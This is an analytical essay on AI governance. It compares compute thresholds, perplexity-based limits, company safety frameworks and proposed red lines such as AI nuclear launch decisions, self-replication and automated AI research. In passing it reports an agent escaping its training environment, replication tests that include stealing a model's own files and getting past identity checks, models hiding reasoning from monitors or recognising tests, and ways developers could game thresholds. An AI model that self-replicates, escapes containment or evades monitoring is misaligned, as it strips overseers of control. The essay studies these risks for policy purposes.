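| US executive order | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government on training and safety tests |
| EU AI Act | Law since August 2024 | 10²⁵ | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to assess and reduce it |
| California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Published safety information and reports of serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties |
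| MIRI draft treaty, lower limit | Proposed November 2025 | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft treaty, upper limit | Proposed November 2025 | 10²⁴ | A ban |

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop it. The treaty's upper limit is the only figure in the table that would be a ban. Under the laws, a developer that passes the threshold may continue but takes on extra duties.

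When American officials chose the figure of 10²⁶ operations in 2023, no known model had used that many, so it applied to future models. The EU's figure was low enough to catch the strongest models of the day. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at about 2 × 10²⁵. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that MIRI set much lower limits because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. Some models close to the frontier had used only slightly more compute than MIRI's limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10²⁴.

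The proposal would back its limits on computation with a limit on hardware. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored site. A secret developer with sixteen of these chips, each running at half its rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in two weeks but would need four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

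Among American legislators, 10²⁶ has become something of a convention. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used the same figure as the executive order, and later state laws kept it after the order was gone. Powers of ten have an advantage over other round numbers, because the next one up is ten times larger and nobody can propose a slightly higher limit that is as easy to remember. But three of them are already in use or proposed as the main limit, and nothing about a model changes at any of them. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic has urged a cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ since June 2026. The convention has also faced little pressure so far, since it only determines who must file reports.

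### Staying under the number

A developer can try to stay below a threshold by dividing the work. Suppose it trains a model in three separate runs of 4 × 10²⁵ operations each. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ exceeds California's threshold, although each run used less than half the threshold amount. SB 53 addresses this by counting all later training of the same model towards the total.

One model's contribution to another is harder to count. A developer can train a large model, keep it in-house and use its answers to train a smaller one, which gains much of the large model's ability with far fewer operations. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines address this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

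In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit all the compute a company spends on improving AI capabilities, to avoid having to decide what counts as one run. They expect companies to relabel their research to escape the limit, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest version would count everything an AI company does. They exempt some safety research and product work so that companies have compute left for it, but somebody then has to judge what each project is for.

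No developer is known to have split a training run to escape one of these laws. Avoiding paperwork is a weak reason to do so, and a ban would give developers a much stronger one.

### Keeping to the number while methods improve

Better training methods are the bigger problem, because they undermine a threshold even if nobody cheats. Epoch AI's *a rosetta stone for ai benchmarks*, a summary of a December 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, estimates that the compute developers need to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The researchers combined the trend in model capabilities with data on training compute to separate gains from better software from those due to more compute.

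After two years, a developer would need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations (10²⁶ ÷ 36) to match a model that originally took 10²⁶. Nobody knows whether methods will keep improving that fast, so the table also shows a slower rate.

| Years later | Operations needed if efficiency rises sixfold a year | If it rises threefold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
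| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

At the faster rate, the computation required falls tenfold about every 15 months, so a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be trained within MIRI's upper limit in a little over two and a half years.

Few older arms limits had this weakness. A 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974. Naval designers between the wars learned to build more capable ships of the same tonnage, for example by welding hulls instead of riveting them, but no one achieved a sixfold gain in a year. The way AI thresholds lose their meaning also differs from salami tactics, because nobody crosses the limit and so there is no breach to respond to.

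In December 2026 Anthropic supplied good evidence that this had already happened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without a single run above that figure. Anthropic had not always expected this. According to a note posted by Willison (2025), the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger.

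SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on each new model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It may not have required one for most of the year's Claude models, but Anthropic publishes such reports anyway.

backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this news undermines most plans for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the news covers only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more compute. He guessed that one of them took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods had since become about three times more efficient, so matching it would still take 10²⁶. If he is right, a small secret cluster could not match that model today, but at the rate of progress Epoch AI estimates, it could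 within a few years.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that even a compute cap below what developers commonly use would not pause AI development. MIRI's researchers reached the same conclusion, which is why their draft also restricts research on better algorithms. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but they would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research. The compute cap would therefore keep its meaning only if the restriction on research, which is much harder to verify, also held.

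### Compute as a first filter

The thresholds are still useful. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before a model exists, a compute threshold exempts the great majority of small developers, and compute depends on expensive chips from very few suppliers.

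The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold. California's SB 53 instead has a state agency recommend updates to its definitions every year.

When a threshold is used to decide whom to inspect, false alarms are acceptable but missing dangerous models is not, so regulators have to keep lowering it as methods improve. Each reduction covers more developers, many of whom pose little risk. California limits the burden by reserving its heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, though a small company with good methods could then escape them. I still expect a threshold to work tolerably for this purpose if somebody keeps it updated.

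### A limit on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI has proposed a measure that takes better methods into account. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one in ten chance, its perplexity is 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

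In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, and published the company's own figures as a start. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, set out a broader plan in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

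The plan says only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

Perplexity has two advantages over compute. The score improves when training methods become more efficient, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

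Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

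A limit on loss set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Loss can fail to track capability for years. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although they were almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025.

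Kaplan also thinks the measure is too easy to game. A developer could adjust the last part of pretraining to make the loss look worse without harming the finished product. Each company measures loss on its own data, so comparing a loss of 0.25 at Anthropic with 0.90 at OpenAI doesn't show which model is better. Outsiders could make the figures comparable by testing every model on the same secret texts, but developers could still game them.

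Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers less safe. He cites four Claude models released in 2026. The larger the pretrained model, the less often it misbehaved in Anthropic's automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is weak, as he partly concedes, because the largest model was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it.

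Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention given to monitoring and to how much of the work AI does. These measures relate more closely to the danger than compute does, but they need more judgement, and a company that dislikes a result has more room to dispute it.

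### Whether a moving limit can be focal

A limit can move and still bind people between moves, so Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, was too quick to dismiss OpenAI's evolving limits as a fancy way of saying that there are none. But a limit works as a focal point only if both sides expect the same one, and they have to reach that agreement again each time it moves.

A fixed timetable would help. The Montreal Protocol reduced ozone-destroying chemicals by dated steps that any government could look up. Negotiators could do the same for AI with a compute limit that fell sixfold every year. But if methods improved only threefold a year, the limit after three years would be eight times stricter than they had intended. Developers would demand a recalculation, which would reopen the argument over the number.

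OpenAI's limits would change when developers met a condition. Finke notes that such a condition should reflect the true risk and be easy to verify, but that these aims usually conflict. "Adequate safeguards" reflects the risk well but is hard to verify, while a date is easy to verify but reflects the risk poorly. He recommends fixing a period in advance and having a new organisation use that time to work out the conditions for what follows.

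It also matters whether a limit rises or falls when it is revised. A compute limit has to fall to keep its meaning, so each revision burdens developers. OpenAI's limits would rise, and it would be hard for outsiders to tell whether a limit rose because monitoring had improved or because a company had a better model ready. An independent judge could tell the difference. According to 机器之心, both companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which would be a start.

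### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The largest developers already have limits of this kind in their own safety frameworks. The frameworks name abilities, such as giving a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon, and list the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Better training methods don't erode such a threshold, because it describes what the model can do. But "substantial" is a matter of degree, and the company usually decides whether its own model has reached the threshold. The law gives it little guidance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the EU AI Act and SB 53 leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined.

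All three of the leading American developers have revised their frameworks.

| Company | First version | Later changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | May 2025: narrows the threats from insiders that its security must withstand. February 2026: drops its promise to stop training on its own if safeguards fall behind |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025: stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk, and says it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards |
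| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February 2025: adds recommended security levels, and says its adherence may depend on what others do. September 2025: adds a threshold for harmful manipulation |

These changes can be seen as learning, because the companies wrote their first versions before anyone knew how to test for most of these abilities. A company that discovers a threshold is badly worded should fix it. Some of the changes also made the frameworks stricter. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added another threshold for biological and similar weapons.

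The case for calling it erosion rests mostly on timing. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released the first model that had to meet it. By the time it gave up its promise to stop, stopping had become far more expensive than in 2023. A limit does little to restrain a company that rewrites it whenever it is about to apply, even if each change has a sensible explanation.

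Both accounts are partly right, and the direction of a change is a fair guide to which one applies. Adding thresholds for newly understood dangers looks like learning. If a company loosens its requirements shortly before a release, that looks like erosion, and the company should have to show that it isn't. The frameworks also still differ in which risks they track. Google DeepMind added manipulation five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, a closely related risk.

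The clauses about rivals resemble the reciprocity that kept gas off European battlefields in the Second World War, but they lack its deterrent. If a developer drops its safeguards, it can expect only that its competitors may drop theirs too, and it might welcome that if safeguards are slowing everyone down.

Companies have sometimes paused or delayed AI development without a threshold that required it. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. In November Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, citing concerns about AI systems that improve themselves.

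## Candidate categorical lines for AI

A fixed limit on training compute allows more capable systems as methods improve, and companies can rewrite their own thresholds. Some scientists and campaigners would rather prohibit certain uses of AI, or certain things an AI system might do, however much compute the system took to train. They call these prohibitions red lines, whether or not anyone has threatened to respond to a breach.

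A meeting in Beijing in March 2024 produced an early list of red lines for AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) names Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of computing's Turing Award, among those who called for red lines at the meeting. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the same series of meetings, puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines.

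### The call for an agreement by the end of 2026

The largest campaign is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two research groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who later proposed perplexity as a measure, also signed.

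The call itself does not define any lines. The campaign's website gives ten examples, but the organisers say that they do not endorse any of them and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions. Leaving the lines undefined probably helped to collect signatures, as vague wording helps to conclude treaties, because somebody worried about mass surveillance and somebody worried about superintelligence could sign the same text.

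In the first six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six subjects came up every time: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This suggests that participants shared the same worries, but not necessarily that they agreed where to draw a line. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes the December 2025 workshop in London, attended by 76 experts from 16 countries. Many of them thought red lines would be purely symbolic without technical means of verification. They expected more from gradual changes to existing laws and coalitions than from a new treaty.

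Governments have mostly called for testing and oversight instead of prohibitions. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A testing requirement does not set a point at which a developer must stop. But the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, argued for common safety limits that month (Arete News, 2026, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*).

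President Trump, by contrast, used his speech to the General Assembly to oppose international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme" (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 23 November, five weeks before the campaign's own deadline, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

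### Six candidates and five tests

The first four tests in the table come from Schelling's argument for categorical lines. For AI it also matters whether somebody has already crossed the line, since a limit that people break every day gives nobody a reason to expect restraint.

The ratings below are judgements, and several would change with the wording.

| Candidate | Difference in kind | Few near rivals | Rival states read it alike | Outsiders can see a breach | Still uncrossed |
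| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No | Apparently |
| No weapons that attack people without human control | Partly | No | No | Rarely | Doubtful |
| No self-replication | Yes, for the act itself | Some | Unclear | Sometimes | Crossed in tests |
| No AI research by AI without humans | Only at the extreme | No | No | No | Probably, but getting closer |
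| No help with mass-casualty weapons | No | No | Partly | Partly, by testing models | Doubtful |
| No superintelligence | No | No | No | Partly | Yes, on most definitions |

### Who decides to launch

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed, according to the White House, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022.

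The red lines campaign proposes a broader line that would also keep AI out of "critical command-and-control decisions". The campaign says on its website that the United States and China have already accepted this principle. That overstates their 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The rule "no launch decisions by AI" separates two kinds of decision-maker, a person and a program, so there is no number to argue about. The one serious alternative is to let a machine retaliate if an attack has killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union came close to this in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, leaders could switch the system on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. Soviet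 planners considered leaving out the officers but decided against it.

The hardest borderline case is a machine that only gives advice. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had his own reasons to doubt the system and correctly judged the report a false alarm. A president who has only a few minutes to decide may have no reason to doubt an AI system that has been right every time before. Experts at the London workshop worried that faster analysis could shorten the time for a decision until human oversight meant very little. The state would still not have crossed the line, because the president would formally be in control.

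There is no public evidence that any government has let an AI system decide on a nuclear launch. But there might be no such evidence even if a government had, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Even a launch would not show whether an AI had made the decision, since a missile looks the same whether a person or a program ordered it. This is the main difference from "no nuclear explosion", where the forbidden act is itself conspicuous.

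### A broader promise in Shenzhen

President Trump and President Xi may have extended the 2024 statement. At their summit in September 2026, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese account summarised in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

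Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" when describing the understanding, but he also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version is much weaker because "major" is a matter of degree, so a state could let a program order one small strike, then a slightly larger one. "Involved" is also looser than "control" in the 2024 statement, since a person who presses a button when a screen prompts him is involved.

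Bessent's account comes from only one side, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, so it would be more valuable if it held, but for now the narrower 2024 statement is the clearer line.

### Weapons that choose their targets

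A coalition of campaign groups has sought a ban on "killer robots" since 2013. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict the rest. The red lines campaign would forbid killing with such weapons "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability".

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. Their expert group was due to finish its work by the end of 2026 and report to a review conference that November. The group works by consensus, so any one government can block a text. The General Assembly, which needs only a majority, voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold further talks, and Russia voted against. In November 2025, the United States joined Russia in opposing another resolution on the subject in the Assembly's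 disarmament committee.

The military powers also mean different things by autonomy. In 2018 China told the expert group that the weapons of concern have five features, including that nobody can stop them once started and that they can learn and expand their own abilities. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so banning it would restrict very little. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each attack.

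If a drone's operator picks out a soldier on a screen, and the drone finishes the attack alone after jamming cuts the radio link, most people would say that the operator chose the target. But the operator could instead mark a trench and let the drone attack whoever it finds there, or mark a square kilometre. Each step gives the drone slightly more of the choice, and there is no obvious place to stop. This makes a rule that a human must choose the target vulnerable to salami tactics.

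Some armies may already have crossed any reasonable line. In 2021 UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, though they did not establish that the drones had killed anyone on their own. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, finds and destroys radar stations without any human decision after launch. It targets equipment rather than people, though the stations may have crews.

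Outsiders would struggle to prove a breach, because the same drone can fly with or without an operator. The London experts added that even when a weapon's design includes a person, nobody can easily verify whether that person is thinking or just "rubber-stamping" the program's suggestions.

### Copying itself

The statement from the Beijing meeting, as quoted in Field and colleagues' interview study (discussed below), reads "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The World Economic Forum (2025) likewise lists unauthorised self-replication among the boundaries AI systems must not cross. The red lines campaign would instead forbid developing systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without authorisation. This rule restricts what a system is able to do, whereas the Beijing wording restricts only what it does.

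A ban on AI self-replication may already have been broken, depending on whether it covers the capability or only replication without human instruction. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told two openly available models to replicate themselves and gave them software that let them operate a computer. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in half the trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. If those results count, developers broke a ban on the capability two years ago, but a ban on uninstructed replication would be intact because the researchers had asked for the copies.

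Copying a file on a computer you already control is also the easy part. In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published a more demanding test, which divided surviving on the internet into 20 groups of tasks, such as renting a server, getting past identity checks and stealing the model's own files. The best model it tried, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. That model is far behind current ones, so its failures on the remaining tasks are weak evidence of what systems can do now.

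The line is fairly sharp for the act of copying, because a copy of the model is either running on somebody else's computer or it isn't. Even the smallest breach could be a large one, as Schelling's argument requires, because one copy can make more. The line is less clear when an agent starts other instances of the same model to share its work, which developers now routinely allow. The model's files never leave the company's computers, but a literal reader could call every new instance a copy. Negotiators could remove most of this ambiguity by forbidding a system to copy its own files to any computer that its operator does not control.

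A developer can watch for a model's files leaving its computers. Finding a copy that has already left is much harder, and anyone can legally copy a model whose files are public. An escape would also raise the question of whom to punish when no government intended the breach, which arms control has rarely had to address.

### The last human in the laboratory

Beijing's phrase "or improve itself" covers automated AI research, which AI companies very much want. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI tools first speed up human researchers, then take over parts of a project, and finally run whole research cycles alone. One professor expected people to become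 the bottleneck, and companies to "try to remove the humans, by all means".

A ban on AI research "without humans" draws the line too late, because it forbids only the removal of the last person, whereas a ban on nuclear weapons forbids even the first weapon. A company could automate 99 per cent of its research, keep one employee to approve the results, and still comply. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would be a clear focal point in Schelling's sense, but the companies have all crossed that line already. Participants in the London workshop observed that AI-driven self-improvement had already begun, so any later limit would be arbitrary.

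The companies' own attempts at a definition show the difficulty. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 has a "critical" threshold for fully automated AI research, at which the company would halt further development until it had adequate safeguards. One sign of reaching the threshold is improving models by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. This test is numerical, and a company could dispute what counts as a generation throughout those months.

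The London participants discussed banning systems that update their own weights while in use. This is closer to a categorical line, since the weights either change or stay fixed. But the rule would still permit an AI system to improve AI by designing its successor.

Rival states may not agree there is a danger. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people in China mostly thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps building better AI at increasing speed, was impossible or years away. This is one person's impression, but a government that holds that view has little reason to accept a burdensome limit. Breaches would also be hard to detect, because 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use.

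### Help with weapons of mass destruction

The red lines campaign would prohibit deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". This candidate has an advantage over the others because governments have already banned biological and chemical weapons. Several of the London experts proposed asking courts to apply the existing conventions to AI instead of creating a new treaty. The body that enforces the chemical weapons ban began listing possible misuses of AI in a March 2026 report.

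The word "facilitate" is the problem. A model that explains how viruses enter cells helps a vaccine researcher, a student and a terrorist in nearly the same way, and so does a textbook. In 2025 Anthropic tried to measure how much a model adds by asking people without the relevant training to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used its model Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. A written plan is not yet a weapon, but the model did facilitate something in the ordinary sense of the word. According to the campaign's own website, in 2025 Anthropic rated the biological risk from its newest models as medium, and OpenAI rated it as high.

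The ban on the weapons is categorical, but the ban on help is a threshold on a continuous scale, and developers have probably passed the lower end of that scale. One practical merit of the ban on help is that outsiders with access to a model can test it for this kind of help without learning how the developer trained it, and anyone can test a model whose files are public.

### No superintelligence

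In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The statement described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. MIRI's draft treaty has the same aim but relies on limits on compute.

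The word "superintelligence" sounds like a category, which may be its main strength. It is memorable, and people can understand it without knowing what a floating-point operation is. But ability increases gradually and unevenly. Suppose a model surpasses every mathematician and programmer, matches a good lawyer, and is worse than a teenager at understanding a film. The developer can cite the film to argue that the model has not crossed the line, and a year later, when the model understands films, cite another weakness. The line also has close rivals, such as AI that equals human ability, or AI that exceeds it only in dangerous subjects.

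American officials have made the word "superintelligence" even less useful by applying it to all AI. Bessent calls the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", which AsiaOne describes as the Trump administration's preferred term. Under that usage, a ban on superintelligence would cover even simple tools such as spelling checkers.

Timing is another weakness. Other states can punish a nuclear test after it happens, because one test does not make the tester too powerful to punish. If a superintelligent system were as dangerous as its opponents fear, punishment afterwards might be useless, so governments would have to act on predictions.

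### "What are the lines?"

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the call's organisers, defended it in an online exchange with a critic who posts as habryka. The critic objected that a red line needs a clear trigger and a drastic response, and that hardly any of the campaign's examples has a clear trigger. Habryka said that people were already using AI for mass surveillance and to impersonate humans, that models were arguably giving some help with weapons of mass destruction, and that they were getting steadily better at replication tests without reaching any natural threshold.

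To illustrate the problem, habryka invented some bad red lines in the style of the campaign's examples. One would prohibit AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial part of the population. It is no vaguer than several of the campaign's own lines, so the wording does not show whether a proposal is a workable line or a complaint. The critic also expected trouble later, when signatories discovered that they had endorsed quite different things.

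Segerie replied that the exact wording had to emerge from negotiation. He also argued that a threshold can be arbitrary and still work. Regulators of nuclear power and aircraft pick a tolerable chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000 a year, and few people object that they could have picked one in 100,000 instead. A technical body could do the same for AI and revise the details as the science improved.

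This is a fair defence of thresholds, but making it means giving up the claim that the lines are special. An aviation regulator's threshold holds because the regulator can ground the aircraft, but nobody can stop the United States or China from running their AI models. As for which examples people have already breached, habryka is right about many but wrong about nuclear launch.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

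Field and colleagues interviewed researchers who were divided on red lines for automated research, though almost all favoured rules requiring companies to disclose more. A forecasting researcher described the central problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A score on a particular test is easy to check, but a model can reach it harmlessly, or become dangerous without reaching it. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger well but gives an inspector nothing to measure.

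Others worried about timing. One said a line could block useful work if drawn too early and would be useless if drawn too late. Another thought any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A company scientist expected verification to be "a nightmare". A former company scientist saw some merit in crude rules and called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

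Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample was not random, so we can infer little from the split about the profession as a whole. The questions also concerned automated research, one of the hardest cases. The forecasting researcher's point would be much weaker against the nuclear line, where the concrete version and the danger are nearly the same thing.

Nuclear inspectors also measure a proxy for the danger, but a state can't build a bomb without the uranium or plutonium they count. Nobody has found an ingredient of dangerous AI that is as essential and as hard to improve upon.

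### The case against any AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether because they think it treats a general-purpose technology as a class of weapon. The same model can write a legal brief, plan a fraud and help to design a protein "with no inspectable change in inventory", so inspectors would have nothing to count.

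They also expect China to cheat. American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, they argue, but the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. In their view, China favours controls because it is behind and would gain if the United States slowed down. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny its rivals advanced chips and the machines that make them.

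Their point about inspection is a strong objection to limits on what a model can do, but it applies less well to limits on how a model is used. For example, a promise not to let a program launch missiles does not depend on counting anything, and it does not matter whether the program can also write legal briefs.

Their history is one-sided. They cite German violations of the Versailles treaty and a poor Soviet record, but the Soviet Union also kept to the 150-kiloton limit, or very nearly, and destroyed its medium-range missiles under inspection. Their remedy is also in some tension with their claim that computing power cannot be inspected or capped, because they want to control exports of the chips that supply it. They admit that smugglers and cloud services evade the existing controls.

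The objection that states would cheat is much stronger for some of the six candidate lines than for others. A state that secretly automated its AI research might gain a decisive lead, while one that secretly let a program launch its missiles would gain a little speed and take on a frightening risk of accidents. The nuclear line may need less policing than the others, because most leaders would not want to cross it even if they could do so undetected.

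### Time, treaties and disasters

Defenders of red lines can point out that the line against using nuclear weapons also took years to form. But governments were not using the weapons during those years, so each year strengthened the expectation that they would not. With autonomous weapons or AI help with biology, small breaches are happening while people discuss the rule, so delay may instead lead everyone to conclude that the line means nothing.

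A treaty could make a line salient that nobody would have noticed otherwise, as the sign does in Schelling's department store example. Governments would still have to agree on the line, and the American government currently objects to having one.

A disaster might change that. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The Geneva Protocol, which followed the gas attacks of the First World War, is a precedent. However, a disaster draws attention to whatever caused it. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down several hospitals, governments might well agree on a line about hospitals that would not restrict automated research.

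Lines on use are clearer than lines on capability, and legislators seem to find them easier to write. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the rules on general-purpose AI in the European Union and 19 other places that host no frontier developer. They found that prohibitions on what people do with a system were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do. The drawback of lines on use, as Schwab and colleagues note, is that enforcement has to wait for harm. That delay is acceptable for most frauds but not for an engineered pandemic.

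### Clear lines and large risks

Of the candidate lines, "no AI decision to launch nuclear weapons" most resembles "no nuclear explosion". It is short, it marks a difference in kind rather than degree, it starts at zero, and two rival powers have endorsed it. Its weakness is that outsiders could not see a breach. A narrow ban on self-replication is the next closest, provided it forbids the act of copying rather than the ability to copy. The other four candidates are thresholds presented as categorical lines, or lines that somebody has probably crossed.

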